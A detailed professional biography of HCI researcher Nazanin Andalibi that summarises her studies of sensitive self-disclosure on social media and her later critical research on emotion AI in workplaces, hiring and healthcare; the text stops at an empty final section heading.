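# Nazanin Andalibi: a professional biography, from doctoral research at Drexel to emotion AI at the University of Michigan

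## What did Andalibi study at Drexel, and what did her doctoral research find?

Nazanin Andalibi is an associate professor at the University of Michigan School of Information who studies how social media and artificial intelligence affect people, especially those living with stigma or distress. She first studied why people do or do not tell others online about painful experiences. She now studies emotion AI, software that its developers claim can detect, infer or predict what people feel from data such as their faces, voices or writing, including feelings they may never have meant to reveal.

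Andalibi's field is human-computer interaction (HCI), which studies how people use computing systems and how those systems affect them. HCI researchers publish much of their work as full conference papers, and most of hers appear at two leading conferences: CHI, which covers all of HCI, and CSCW, which covers computing in groups and society. Her doctoral subject was sensitive disclosure, which means telling others about a painful or stigmatized experience, such as pregnancy loss, abuse or depression. Disclosure can bring support, but it can also bring blame or an awkward silence, and many people who might benefit from support never ask for it.

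Andalibi earned a bachelor's degree in theoretical computer science at Sharif University of Technology in Iran, a master's in socio-technical systems at Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey, and then a doctorate at Drexel University in Philadelphia, according to her University of Michigan School of Information faculty profile, *Nazanin Andalibi*. The profile lists the doctorate's subject as "Information Studies". Drexel's record of her April 2018 dissertation, *Self-disclosure and response behaviors in socially stigmatized contexts on social media*, lists the degree only as a PhD and the academic unit as information science, so the first label may refer to the degree and the second to the department. Her advisor was Andrea Forte, a Drexel professor who studies how different groups of people adopt social media and other new technologies.

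### What people post on Reddit and Instagram

Some of Andalibi's early studies analyzed disclosures that strangers had already made in public. One examined posts about sexual abuse on Reddit, a site of topic forums where people write under pseudonyms. Some users hide their identity further with a "throwaway", an account they use once and abandon. According to Drexel University's *Survivors of Sexual Abuse Find Support In Online 'Anonymity'*, the researchers gathered more than 2,000 posts from ten months of 2014 in three abuse-related forums and analyzed a random 200, about half of them from throwaways. They combined close reading with statistical tests. In *Understanding Social Media Disclosures of Sexual Abuse*, Andalibi, Haimson and colleagues (2016) found that people posting from throwaways were significantly more likely to seek support, and that men were significantly more likely to use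 throwaways when they wrote about abuse.

The association could mean that anonymity makes it safer to ask for help, which is the more natural reading, or that the people most in need of help were also the ones who took the trouble to open a second account. A sample of posts cannot distinguish between these explanations.

In a follow-up study of the replies, *Social Support, Reciprocity, and Anonymity in Responses to Sexual Abuse Disclosures*, Andalibi, Haimson and colleagues (2018) found that posts seeking support received more comments. People commenting from throwaway accounts tended to reply to posts from other throwaway accounts, and some disclosed their own abuse there. They found no association between anonymous commenting and aggressive or unsupportive comments, despite a common worry that anonymity makes people cruel. This may not hold across the rest of Reddit, because forums about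 abuse have their own members and moderators.

Over the same period Andalibi was studying Instagram, which also allows pseudonyms but centers on pictures. Andalibi, Ozturk and Forte (2015) sorted depression-related posts by content in a pilot study, *Depression-related Imagery on Instagram*. The much larger full study started from more than 95,000 photos that 24,920 users had tagged "#depression" within a month, according to Drexel University's *Unfiltered*. The researchers sampled 800 posts, labelled the images, captions and comments by hand, and then tested which kinds of post drew which kinds of comment.

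Andalibi, Ozturk and Forte (2017) report in *Sensitive Self-disclosures, Responses, and Social Support on Instagram* that 41 percent of the Instagram posts they studied drew supportive comments. Posts that disclosed an illness drew more than twice as many supportive comments as posts that did not, and posts asking for support attracted significantly more comments. The researchers saw little aggression and little encouragement of harmful behavior.

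Eating-disorder posts did not attract a significant number of comments favoring the disorder. But Drexel University reported that people who posted about self-harm were as likely to hear from sympathizers who also self-harmed as from people who begged them to stop. Such sympathy might comfort some readers but encourage others to self-harm. Andalibi left open whether people used Instagram as a community in favor of self-harm or eating disorders. She said researchers did not yet know how posters perceived the comments or how the comments affected their wellbeing.

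The sample is also limited because people use the same hashtag for different reasons. *Hashtagging depression on Instagram*, a later study of the related tag "#depressed", found that only a minority of posts seemed to explicitly convey the experience of depression, and that humor and memes were common. The 41 percent is therefore a share of tagged posts and doesn't measure how likely a depressed person who posts is to find support.

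### Why a woman posts, hints or says nothing

Public posts cannot reveal anything about people who kept quiet, so for her dissertation Andalibi turned to interviews about pregnancy loss, an experience people seldom discuss. About one in five pregnancies in the United States ends in loss, yet roughly 55 percent of people believe that it is rare. Drexel University linked this gap to stigma and isolation in a news release. Andalibi interviewed 27 women in the US who used social media and had lost a pregnancy within the previous two years. She took a phenomenological approach, asking them to describe the experience as they had lived it. She and Forte concentrated on what they call identified sites, such as Facebook, where people use their real names and know most of their contacts.

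In *Announcing Pregnancy Loss on Facebook*, Andalibi and Forte (2018) used the interviews to build what they call a decision-making framework. In the dissertation, the framework has six types of factor: the self, the audience, the network, society, the platform and its affordances (the actions it makes possible), and time.

An invented case shows how they work together. A woman announces her pregnancy on Facebook and miscarries a few weeks later. The considerations that follow come from the women Andalibi interviewed, as she described them in an October 2018 essay for The Conversation, which the University of Michigan School of Information reprinted as *When ‘what’s on your mind’ is tragic, not happy* (2019).

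Some factors concern the woman herself, who may want to begin healing, find support, or leave a public trace that the baby existed. Others concern her audience. Everyone who saw the announcement will eventually ask where the baby pictures are, and a post would head off the question, but some of the same people may respond badly. Facebook's main affordance here is that she can tell everyone at once and skip a series of painful conversations. One interviewee, quoted by Drexel University, preferred this because "I didn't want to feel like I had to manage their feelings". Posting is also easier if friends in her network have already posted about their own losses. Societal stigma may keep her from posting, or she may post to weaken it. All of these factors change over time, and she may be able to write in the sixth month what she could not write in the first week.

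The framework does not weight these factors, so it cannot predict whether a woman will post. It helps organize what she says about her decision afterwards, and it could help a designer see which considerations a new feature might affect.

She also has options between posting openly and staying silent. When they first posted to people they knew, 12 of the 27 women announced the loss directly and explicitly, and 13 disclosed it indirectly. In the dissertation, Andalibi describes two broad kinds of indirect disclosure. A person can hint, so that readers have to infer the message, or have someone else tell the news openly. Andalibi further sorted the strategies by how explicit the content is, who created it and who shares it. The woman in the example might post an article about miscarriage, a painting, or a photo of the dinner she ate on the night of the loss, which would mean nothing to most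 people who saw it. Or she might ask her sister to tell the family.

A woman who hints can take the hint back. One interviewee told Andalibi that "we flirt with that idea by sharing other things and seeing what happens"; if the replies are cold, she can pass off what she shared as just a quotation. Some women went on from hints to a direct post. Others first used Reddit, under a pseudonym, to work out what to say and how people might take it, and then told their Facebook contacts. This connects the interviews with the earlier work on throwaway accounts by showing that the same person can use anonymous and identified sites for different purposes, sometimes in sequence.

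### How one disclosure leads to another

The most original idea in the dissertation is network-level reciprocal disclosure. Psychologists had long described reciprocity between two people, in which one confides something and the other does so in return. Andalibi and Forte argue that something similar can happen across a whole network of contacts. A woman who has lost a pregnancy sees an acquaintance post about a miscarriage and learns that she is not the only one. The replies are kinder than she had feared, so she decides the stigma is weaker than she thought. She then posts to all of her own contacts, and one of them goes through the same steps. Some women also posted so that later readers who had lost a pregnancy would feel less alone.

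Several interviewees said that Pregnancy and Infant Loss Awareness Month, in October, gave them an occasion to speak, and Andalibi and Forte conclude that such campaigns enable many women to disclose who would otherwise have kept silent. The campaigns also make the theory harder to test, because a woman sees the campaign and her friends' posts in the same few weeks, and her recollection is weak evidence of which one prompted her to speak. To measure the effect of friends' posts, researchers would have to follow a network over time and compare people who saw a friend's disclosure with similar people who did not.

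In The Triangle's *CCI researchers study social media and stigmatized stories* (2018), Andalibi said the idea could also explain disclosures of mental illness and the #MeToo movement, in which people described sexual harassment and assault under a shared hashtag. The interviews contain no evidence on #MeToo, and she called the mechanism "likely" when she discussed the movement with Drexel's news office. Researchers at Northeastern University later used part of the framework in a study of #MeToo disclosures.

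### What the readers do

After the woman posts, her friends also have to decide how to respond. Andalibi and Forte studied this decision by combining interviews with vignettes, short invented scenarios to which participants say how they would respond. *Responding to Sensitive Disclosures on Social Media* (Andalibi and Forte, 2018) groups the factors in the decision under the self (the friend responding), the poster and the context of the disclosure. Context covers the relationship between the two people, the timing and the social setting.

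One of the poster's friends might have lost a pregnancy herself and told no one. She wants to comfort the poster, but explaining why she understands would reveal her own loss to everyone reading the comments, and even looking at the thread may upset her. She might write privately or do nothing. If she does nothing, she would be protecting her own privacy and wellbeing, but the poster may well take her silence for indifference. If she writes privately, her support would be invisible to the next woman who reads the replies to judge whether it is safe to speak. Andalibi and Forte therefore ask for privacy controls for responders as well as posters, and for ways to make support across a network more visible.

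Vignettes let a researcher show many people the same situation, which real posts don't allow. But participants report only what they think they would do, and they may overstate their kindness because being kind to an imaginary friend takes no effort.

### How far the findings reach

The 27 interviews can reveal reasons that counting posts would miss, but not how common each reason is, so the split of 12 and 13 is not an estimate for women in general. The women were all in the US, all used social media, and had all agreed to talk to a researcher about their loss. Only one participant was LGBTQ. The same six types of factor reappear in Andalibi's *Disclosure, Privacy, and Stigma on Social Media*, a later article on women who had not disclosed on identified sites. Andalibi and colleagues at Michigan afterwards interviewed 17 LGBTQ people who had lost pregnancies and found that the factors still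 applied, though LGBTQ identity changed the form they took, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *LGBTQ identity shapes pregnancy loss disclosure decisions on social media* (2021), which lists five types of factor and omits time. These results are encouraging for the framework, but they also come from interviews in the same research program, and the six categories are broad enough to cover most reasons a person could give.

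Based on this work, Andalibi and Forte suggested that Facebook add pregnancy loss to its list of life events, which already included expecting a baby, and that its news feed show sensitive disclosures to people likely to have had the same experience. They also suggested that a site predict how many of a user's contacts might have lost a pregnancy, so that she could see how common it is. Even if the site showed only a number, it would be inferring something most of those contacts had chosen not to mention. The privacy of such inferences became a central subject of Andalibi's later research.

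The two also designed Not Alone, a prototype mobile app that put network-level reciprocal disclosure into practice. *The miscarriage circle of care*, a review of online support after miscarriage, questions how an app built around informal support would fit with standard care. The review adds that only one online program of psychological support for women who have miscarried, from a different team, had been tested in a randomized controlled trial. It remains unknown whether Not Alone would have helped anyone.

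### Collaborators, funding and awards

Forte co-wrote the Reddit and Instagram papers and the study of pregnancy loss announcements on Facebook. Oliver Haimson, then at the University of California, Irvine, and Munmun De Choudhury of the Georgia Institute of Technology worked on both Reddit papers. In 2017 they also worked with Andalibi on a study of how people disclose breakups on Facebook. Pinar Ozturk worked on the two Instagram papers as a doctoral candidate at Stevens, where Andalibi had earned her master's.

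The National Science Foundation (NSF) funded much of the research. Andalibi and her co-authors credited NSF grant 1253302 in the 2017 Instagram paper, the Facebook paper and both 2018 journal articles. Drexel's record of the 2016 Reddit paper lists no grant. Grant 1253302 was probably the CAREER award, a five-year NSF grant for early-career faculty, that Forte won in 2013. Drexel University's *NSF CAREER awards* (2013) describes Forte's project, on participatory information gathering and the teaching of computing, but doesn't give the grant number. Andalibi later won a CAREER award too.

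The Instagram paper earned an honorable mention at CSCW. Drexel gave Andalibi two Outstanding Promise awards, one from its Graduate College and one from the College of Computing & Informatics. Michigan's profile does not give the years. She finished her dissertation in 2018 and joined the Michigan faculty that year.

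## How did she come to Michigan, and why did she turn to emotion AI?

Andalibi joined the University of Michigan School of Information in 2018 as what Hindi (2025), in *11 UMSI faculty promotions receive Board of Regents approval*, called a "presidential research fellow". She became an assistant professor there in the fall of 2019. In August of that year, Sendra (2019), in *UMSI welcomes new faculty in fall 2019*, announced that Andalibi was leaving a postdoctoral fellowship at the school and "moving to the tenure track", the path to a permanent post.

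The University of Michigan uses its President's Postdoctoral Fellowship partly to recruit professors. An applicant first finds a Michigan professor willing to act as mentor, and the professor's department then writes a letter. The university's *Expectations for Host Departments* says the letter should describe how interested the department is in hiring the applicant to a tenure-track position. Fellows receive a salary for twelve months, with a possible renewal, and spend the time on research instead of teaching, according to *Terms of Appointment*. The department is expected to consider the fellow for a faculty post, and the president and provost have committed money for such posts. Eight former fellows were already assistant professors when the university invited applications in September 2017, according to *Applicants sought for President’s Postdoctoral Fellowship Program*.

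The program looks for scholars who will contribute to diversity and equal opportunity. In a later call for applicants, *University of Michigan School of Information PPFP*, Schoenebeck (2020) asked for research on groups "historically underserved by academic research". Andalibi's work on stigma fits that description well.

She may not have held this fellowship. The University of Michigan School of Information's *UMSI welcomes new faculty in fall 2018* (2018) names two new presidential fellows, Julie Hui and Oliver Haimson (Andalibi's co-author on the Reddit papers), but doesn't mention her. A year later Sendra gave Haimson the presidential title and called Andalibi only a postdoctoral fellow. She may have won the presidential fellowship after the July 2018 announcement, or the 2025 notice may have used the title loosely.

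### What goes into emotion AI and what comes out

Emotion AI can use almost any data a person produces. *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media* (Andalibi and Buss, 2020) lists social media behavior, use of streaming services, voice, facial expressions, body language and biometrics. Other systems use search histories, or heart rate and body temperature from a wearable device.

The output is usually a label, and much of the research follows the six basic emotions proposed by the psychologist Paul Ekman: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. Other systems rate a feeling on continuous scales, such as how pleasant and how intense it is. Some estimate a condition such as depression, or predict how a person will feel later. The operator can then use the result to choose an advertisement, reorder a news feed or alert someone.

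In *Data Subjects’ Conceptualizations of and Attitudes Toward Automatic Emotion Recognition-Enabled Wellbeing Interventions* (2021), Roemmich and Andalibi describe how Facebook's suicide prevention system uses language models to flag users who seem to be at risk of imminent harm. Facebook offers these users a crisis line and a chat with a crisis worker, and a human reviewer decides whether to involve the police.

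Advertisers, employers, healthcare providers, schools, carmakers, political campaigns and police forces also use emotion AI or are interested in it. At the Sochi Olympics, Russian officials analyzed video of facial muscle vibrations to pick out agitated spectators. Andalibi and Buss cited a forecast that the emotion AI market would grow from $123 million in 2017 to $3.8 billion by 2025. They also noted that psychologists disagree about whether anyone can readily infer someone's emotions from facial movements.

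### From choosing to reveal a feeling to having it inferred

Disclosure research is about how people decide to reveal their feelings, but emotion AI can expose feelings they haven't decided to reveal. If a platform's software correctly inferred grief from a hint such as the dinner photo, the platform would have information the woman had kept from most of her friends, and she might never find out.

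Citations in the early emotion AI papers link them to Andalibi's disclosure research. Andalibi and Buss defined "emotional data" as data from which emotional states can be inferred. Their examples were someone writing that they are sad and a black-and-white picture that someone took while sad, and they cited one of Andalibi's disclosure papers for each. They also cited other researchers' attempts to find visual markers of depression in Instagram images.

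Andalibi gave a broader account of her motives in *Exploring Emotion AI and Justice*, a 2026 interview with Digital Futures, a research center in Stockholm. She attributed her focus on marginality and justice to a personal commitment to equity, care and voices that are "too often overlooked". She uses "marginality" to mean marginalized experiences, such as pregnancy loss and abortion, as well as marginalized identities. On this account, she studies both disclosure and emotion AI to understand whom technology fails.

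Two of her objections to emotion AI in the interview are nonetheless close to her disclosure research. She said people in stigmatized situations often manage their emotional expression strategically, as the women who hinted at a pregnancy loss had done. She also said emotion AI shifts "interpretive authority from individuals to institutions". The interviewer didn't ask how she came to change subjects, so the interview doesn't show whether her disclosure research led to her work on emotion AI.

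Better evidence comes from a grant she won from the NSF in 2020. According to its abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, privacy and emotion are "related concepts". Sharing a feeling can help a person but involves "privacy calculations", while AI infers feelings "in ways often unknown to users". Andalibi and Buss made the same argument in nearly the same words, citing her Instagram study for the benefits of sharing and her Facebook study for the complexity of the decision. So, at least in 2020, Andalibi presented emotion AI as a problem that followed from what she knew about disclosure. She later advertised for a postdoctoral researcher to study emotion AI and "more broadly technologies that infer sensitive information about people", according to AoIR's *Postdoc at University of Michigan School of Information*, a message to a mailing list for internet researchers.

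The grant, SES-2020872, provided $239,054 from May 2020 to April 2022. According to the University of Michigan, it came from an NSF program for exploratory work on potentially transformative ideas. The team planned to analyze patents and other documents to see how technologists and academics justify emotion recognition, what uses they imagine, and what those uses imply for privacy and society. It also planned to use interviews, vignettes and focus groups to study what social media users think of the technology. The team aimed to produce guidelines for judging whether a system is compatible with people's values.

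The project started from the premise that emotion recognition "can prioritize the privacy and preferences of the humans" it affects. This is more hopeful than the 2026 interview, in which Andalibi called the validity of such systems questionable. Andalibi summarized the project in *Towards Accounting for the Human in Emotion Recognition Technologies*, a slide for a 2022 meeting of grant holders. She listed findings about social media users, the group in the original plan, and also about workplaces, healthcare and hiring, but did not list a finished framework.

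The grant cannot have caused the turn, because the research was already under way. *Attitudes and Folk Theories of Data Subjects on Transparency and Accuracy* (Grill and Andalibi, 2022) dates the first interviews to summer 2019, when Andalibi was still a fellow. The first paper came out in April 2020, a month before the funding began. Public descriptions of her work took longer to change. The school's August 2019 announcement and the biography that Social Science Space lists with a January 2021 article both mention her work on sensitive disclosure but not emotion AI.

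### Thirteen interviews and three papers

The first three papers on social media users appear to share one set of 13 interviews, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation. The 2020 and 2022 papers print the same table of participants. The 2021 paper reports the same 100 survey responses, 20 invitations and 13 interviews, and the same average interview length of 106 minutes.

The researchers recruited US adults through their own social media accounts and through Craigslist pages for Detroit and Houston, which they chose for their diversity. They picked people who had had both good and bad experiences in the past year, such as a new job or a breakup, and had posted about them. Nine participants were women and one was a man. Eight were white, and 11 had at least a college degree. They were 20 to 58 years old.

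Each participant thought of a real experience and imagined that the site where they had posted about it had used computational methods to detect what they felt. The scenarios covered people who had stated their feelings outright, only hinted at them, or disclosed nothing. Andalibi had drawn the same distinctions in her disclosure research. The researchers used the scenarios to start conversation and did not match answers to versions, so the papers do not show whether people object more when software detects a feeling from a hint than from a plain statement.

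Andalibi and Buss found that most participants reacted badly. They considered emotions more intimate than other personal data, and one compared emotional data to a therapist's notes. Some objected regardless of the purpose: "Good or bad it's still an invasion of privacy." Others said their reaction would depend on what the company did with the result. Several objected more to predicting future feelings than to detecting present ones, partly because they couldn't predict their own. Four of the 13 were not entirely uncomfortable, either because they assumed it already happened or because they posted nothing controversial.

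One participant, a woman with depression, feared that her feed would show her more sad articles because she was drawn to them. Another worried that a machine's guess could become an "emotion of record", the only surviving account of how a dead person had felt. Others raised concerns about political manipulation or advertisers targeting people at vulnerable moments.

Many said that if they knew a site was doing this, they would post less, post more vaguely or leave. Some of the women in Andalibi's dissertation had used vague posts to test their friends' reactions, whereas these participants would use them to hide from the platform. Andalibi and Buss pointed out that people who depend on social media for support would lose the most by withdrawing. They acknowledged that such answers are weak evidence of what people will do, and treated them as evidence of people's values. They concluded that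 researchers, companies and policymakers should treat emotional data as sensitive.

Thirteen interviewees are too few to show how common these attitudes are, but an earlier UK survey by the researcher Andrew McStay, which Andalibi and Buss cite, found similar ones. About 51 percent of respondents were uncomfortable with emotion recognition, and another 31 percent accepted it only if it was anonymous. Only about 8 percent were comfortable with inferences linked to them personally, the kind described in the interview scenarios.

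Roemmich and Andalibi also studied a use that sounds more benign, in which a site infers that someone is struggling and steps in to help. Most participants disliked this too. They compared the software with the people who normally give such help and doubted it could have authentic care, expertise, morality or the goodwill that comes from shared humanity. One participant who had been suicidal said being shown a hotline number had not seemed very effective. A minority saw possible benefits for other people, such as wider access to support or the prevention of serious harm.

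Participants' acceptance of the interventions depended on accuracy, sensitivity to context and a good outcome. Roemmich and Andalibi said they did not aim to judge whether such interventions should exist, but concluded that the ones participants imagined were incompatible with trustworthy AI under current US practice and regulation. One reason was that US protections for medical data do not cover the AI's inferences, so a company can sell them to insurers or advertisers. The paper received an honorable mention at CSCW.

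Most of the participants had to imagine the technology they were reacting to. They spoke in 2019, before fluent chatbots were common, and people who have since confided in one might compare software with human helpers differently.

Grill and Andalibi examined the same people's folk theories, the informal explanations non-experts form of systems they can't see inside. Some participants assumed that emotion recognition must be accurate because it is AI. Others doubted that any technology could detect a person's inner feelings, or said emotions depend too much on the situation and other people. Participants also wanted to know that detection was happening, how it worked and what it was for, partly so they could dispute the results.

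Many found the prospect of high accuracy uncomfortable, and some saw it as a threat to their agency. In the wellbeing paper, accuracy made an intervention more acceptable, but both findings can hold. A wrong inference may lead to unwanted help for someone who is fine, while a correct one may expose someone who wanted to keep quiet. More accurate software would reduce the first problem but worsen the second. This is the most useful result of the early studies, because developers cannot answer the privacy objection by improving their models. Grill and Andalibi called the folk theories preliminary and left the question of how many people hold them to future surveys.

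### The older research continues

Andalibi continued to study social media after she took up emotion AI. Nadia Karizat, a Michigan doctoral candidate, lists six papers with Andalibi from 2021 to 2025, and only two concern emotion AI. The earliest is a 2021 study of TikTok users' folk theories about how its algorithm treats identity, and of how they resist it. A 2023 paper examines why people return to their old posts about weight, and a 2025 paper examines how Arab women and non-binary people in the US understand consent on dating apps. Because the list covers Andalibi's work with only one co-author, it can't show the balance of her research as a whole.

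She also continued to study disclosure. In July 2023 the University of Michigan School of Information described a TikTok study by Andalibi and Kristen Barta, a postdoctoral fellow there. They argued that anonymity lowers the risks of disclosing personal experiences on TikTok, much as Andalibi had argued about throwaway accounts on Reddit.

Her research on reproductive health has widened from pregnancy loss to abortion and privacy. In October 2025 Karizat, Nora McDonald and Andalibi published *Laboring Towards Sociotechnical Reproductive Privacy in a Post-Roe United States*, which considers the identities, technologies and actors involved in reproductive privacy. In 2022 the Supreme Court had overturned Roe v. Wade, the 1973 decision that protected abortion rights nationwide. Where abortion is illegal, a message or search history that reveals a pregnancy can become evidence, so people have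 legal reasons to keep it private as well as fear of stigma. Andalibi also has a project on endometriosis, a chronic and often painful condition in which tissue like the lining of the uterus grows outside it. In the Digital Futures interview she called her reproductive health research "earlier and ongoing".

Emotion AI is better described as an addition to Andalibi's earlier research than as a shift away from it, although the balance has changed. The 2020 grant and the book she was writing in 2026 are both about emotion AI, but her University of Michigan School of Information profile still lists self-disclosure, reproductive health and endometriosis alongside it.

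## What has her emotion AI research found, and what does she argue from it?

Participants in Andalibi's early interviews said they might leave a social media site that inferred their feelings. An employee cannot leave a job so easily, and a job applicant or patient may not be free to refuse emotion AI. She later studied its use in workplaces, hiring and health care, where a guess about someone's mood could affect their pay or treatment.

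### What inventors promise and what workers expect

In 2023 Karen Boyd and Andalibi published an analysis of 86 patent applications for emotion recognition at work. In an article on the website of UMSI, her school at Michigan, Andalibi said the applicants claimed their systems would support employees' wellbeing, keep workplaces safe, raise productivity and help managers decide whom to promote or fire. These aims conflict, since a system that detects an employee's distress to offer help could also give a manager a reason to fire that employee. But patent applications only describe what inventors hope to sell, and many of these products may never reach a workplace.

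In the same article, which also ran in The Conversation, Andalibi wrote that over 50 percent of large US employers use emotion AI to infer employees' internal states. The closest figure in her research papers is a forecast. *Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) cites an industry estimate that 50 percent of US employers would use emotion AI to monitor mental wellbeing by 2024. If that was her source, the article presents a prediction about all employers as a fact about large ones. *The Price of Emotion* (Kempe, 2024) gives a lower figure of at least 25 percent of Fortune 500 companies as of 2019. None of these figures is a reliable count of how many employers use emotion AI now.

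Market forecasts differ even more. In *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (2025), an essay for the computing magazine Interactions, Andalibi said the market would reach $446.6 billion by 2032. Kempe gives $13.8 billion for the same year. The gap may be partly because Andalibi's figure comes from a forecast for affective computing, the broader field from which emotion AI grew.

For *Emotion AI at Work*, the researchers interviewed 15 US workers for about 90 minutes each. Six knew they had been subject to emotion AI at work. The other nine responded to scenarios based on monitoring their employers already did. For example, a worker whose employer had video cameras imagined that the cameras could also detect moods. The interviewers avoided the words "AI", "surveillance" and "mental health" unless the participant used them first.

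Participants saw emotion AI as a deep violation of privacy. Roemmich and colleagues also connected it to emotional labor, the effort of displaying the feelings a job expects, whatever one actually feels. Suppose a call center worker is upset about something at home. Her employer already expects her to sound cheerful, and software that scores her voice would enforce that expectation on every call. She might then fake cheerfulness both to meet the expectation and to keep the software from revealing to her employer that she is upset.

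The researchers proposed that people have a right to emotional privacy, meaning control over whether others learn or infer what they feel. They drew partly on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that the flow of information should follow the norms of the setting it came from. A worker might tell a colleague over lunch that she is upset. If software infers the same thing from her calls and passes it to her manager, it breaks the norms under which she chose to speak.

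The team used a survey to look for similar concerns among many more people. In *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (2023), Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues analyzed written answers from 395 US adults. Of these, 289 came from a sample matched to the national population by age, sex and race. The other 106 came from groups the researchers thought more likely to suffer harm: people of color, trans and nonbinary people, and people with experience of mental illness.

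Respondents read short scenarios about potentially beneficial uses, then described the benefits and concerns they saw. About 32 percent saw no benefit to themselves, even though the scenarios had suggested some. Others thought the technology might improve their wellbeing or reduce bias, but feared that employers would use it against them. Some expected to perform whatever emotions the system favored, and others said they might quit. Of those who saw no benefit, 71.7 percent belonged to a marginalized group. Because the researchers deliberately recruited extra people from such groups, this percentage alone does not show that members of these groups were more skeptical than other respondents.

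Andalibi argues in her Interactions essay that workers often fear harm in the areas where vendors promise improvement. Vendors say monitoring will raise performance, but workers say it would make them anxious and distract them as they tried to get a favorable reading.

The main limit of her emotion AI research is that most of the evidence consists of people's expectations and perceptions. People who say they would quit might stay, and people who expect to be anxious might get used to the software or find it worse than they feared. Workers who know they have been subject to emotion AI are hard to find, partly because an employer can add it to existing monitoring without telling anyone. A study that measured stress and performance before and after a company introduced a system would provide much stronger evidence, but it would probably need the company's cooperation.

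### Job interviews and mental healthcare

Employers can also use emotion AI to choose whom to hire. Andalibi and three colleagues analyzed the public claims of 229 vendors, who promised unbiased hiring and insight into who candidates really are. Cassidy Pyle, Kat Roemmich and Andalibi later interviewed 14 US job seekers who had experienced interviews that used emotion AI. Some had done asynchronous video interviews, in which applicants record answers for the employer to assess later.

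These participants had at least encountered the technology. According to Andalibi's essay, they worried about inaccurate and discriminatory inferences, and about companies selling or leaking the results. They also described the strain of displaying emotions that felt unnatural but might score well. One concern was that a system might expect women to smile more. They appreciated only the convenience of interviewing remotely at a time they chose, which, Andalibi pointed out, "does not require AI". Their accounts are good evidence of how such interviews feel, but they can't establish that the software kept anyone from getting a job, since applicants would rarely know what it inferred or how much weight the employer gave it.

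*Emotion AI Use in U.S. Mental Healthcare* (2024), by Roemmich, Corvite and colleagues, analyzes written answers from US adults on that subject. It had 395 respondents, the same number as the workplace paper, which suggests that both used the same survey, so the two papers should probably not count as independent evidence. The subtitle describes the technology as "Potentially Unjust and Techno-Solutionist". Techno-solutionism means treating a social problem as one that a technical product can fix.

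Proponents say emotion AI could improve diagnosis by removing the clinician's bias. Andalibi answers that patients could lose influence over decisions about their care. If a patient says she is feeling better but the software labels her depressed, a clinician might trust the software. Andalibi cites a study of patent applications, led by Nadia Karizat, for this point, so it is a warning about how hospitals might use the technology rather than an account of actual cases.

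### What the American public thinks

The broadest study is a survey that Andalibi and Alexis Shore Ingber, a research fellow at the school, presented at CHI in 2025 as *Public Perceptions About Emotion AI Use Across Contexts in the United States*. Nearly 600 people rated their comfort with emotion AI in 11 contexts, including job interviews, border control, cars and children's toys. Comfort was low in all of them, according to UMSI's *Feeling unheard* (2025). It was highest in healthcare. People were somewhat more comfortable with software that detects happiness or surprise.

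The university's announcement, headlined "Feeling unheard: Marginalized voices ring out against emotion AI", says that "minorities and individuals with disabilities" reported significantly lower comfort. But it later says that people of color generally reported more comfort than white people in most contexts, with exceptions such as public spaces and job interviews. The headline is therefore misleading about race. The two statements are compatible only if "minorities" refers to other groups, such as gender minorities.

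Another paper from the same year, by Oliver Haimson, Andalibi and others, makes that reading plausible. Its title states that nonbinary, transgender and disabled people report more negative attitudes toward AI. Hindi (2025), in *ACM FAccT 2025*, lists it among the Michigan research at that year's FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Together, the results suggest that marginalized groups differ from each other, and that researchers lose important information when they combine these groups.

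The finding on race also complicates the reasoning behind Andalibi's studies. Corvite and colleagues said they asked data subjects, the people whose data a system collects, because these people are better placed than others to recognize harm. But the same paper cites a study by Lauren Rhue in which facial emotion recognition assigned more negative emotions to Black faces, however much the person smiled. If people of color are more comfortable with a technology that may misread them more often, comfort is a poor guide to who is at risk. The survey is still useful because comfort matters for consent and for how people behave under monitoring, but researchers need to test the systems directly to find out whom the systems harm.

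Many respondents may also have been unfamiliar with the technology they were judging. Georgia Tech (2025) reported that most people do not know emotion AI exists, even though it has shaped decisions in hiring, education and public safety. Noura Howell, a design researcher there, and two doctoral students held workshops across Atlanta where people could try it and discuss their impressions. Opinions formed this way might be more or less favorable than survey answers.

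Ingber, Haimson and Andalibi studied what shapes these opinions in *Distinguishing Emotion AI*, which they presented at FAccT in 2025. The subtitle names three kinds of factor: the data that go into the system, who receives the inferences, and the identity of the person giving the opinion. According to a vendor's summary of the paper, Own Your AI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, perceptions of emotion AI were 1.49 points lower than those of AI in general. A vendor's summary is weak support for so exact a number, but if the direction is right, the discomfort in the CHI survey is more than a general dislike of AI.

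### Harms that accurate software would leave in place

Many critics of emotion AI argue that it does not work. Roemmich and colleagues, for example, cite a workplace study in which leading metrics did not match what employees said they felt. A developer could reply that better models and more varied training data will solve this problem.

Andalibi's central argument is that some harms would remain even if the call center's software became accurate and equally reliable for every group. Accuracy would make the loss of privacy worse, as the early social media interviews had suggested, because the worker's manager would now know she was upset. She would also still have to manage her emotions to protect her position, and a perfect system might increase this burden. A cheerful voice may fool current software, but if the software could detect the feeling underneath, she would have to try to change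 how she felt. Corvite and colleagues also argue from their survey that key harms would persist even if developers solved the problems of accuracy and bias.

How much a worker loses depends largely on her employer's power. She loses little if only she sees the result, but much more if her manager can use it to set her pay. Andalibi makes power central in the abstract of her January 2024 talk, *Emotion AI in the Future of Work*, where she calls the technology "sociotechnical, political" and says that it "enacts/shifts power".

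In *Technical Solutions to Emotion AI's Privacy Harms*, Chowdhary, Ingber and Andalibi (2025) tested whether technical safeguards could solve the privacy problem. They reviewed 62 technical papers from 2019 to 2024, selected from a pool of 3,815. The papers used methods such as encryption and federated learning, which trains a model on data that stay on people's own devices. Another method, differential privacy, prevents anyone from working out whether a particular person's data contributed to a result.

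Chowdhary and colleagues found that 39 of the 62 papers treated the input data, such as recordings of faces or voices, as sensitive. Far fewer treated the output, the inference about what someone feels, as sensitive. In the call center, encryption could protect the worker's recordings from hackers and federated learning could keep them on her computer, but her manager would still receive a report that she was upset. Only four papers substantively discussed data subjects' own concerns about input data. The reviewers concluded that technical methods can address some privacy concerns but leave key ones in place, and suggested that researchers could even refuse to design emotion AI.

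The review is some of the best support for Andalibi's argument, because it examines what engineers have built instead of what people imagine. It doesn't rule out a technical solution. A system could, for instance, give its inferences only to the person they describe, but then employers would not get the information that many workplace products are supposed to give them.

### The case for emotion AI

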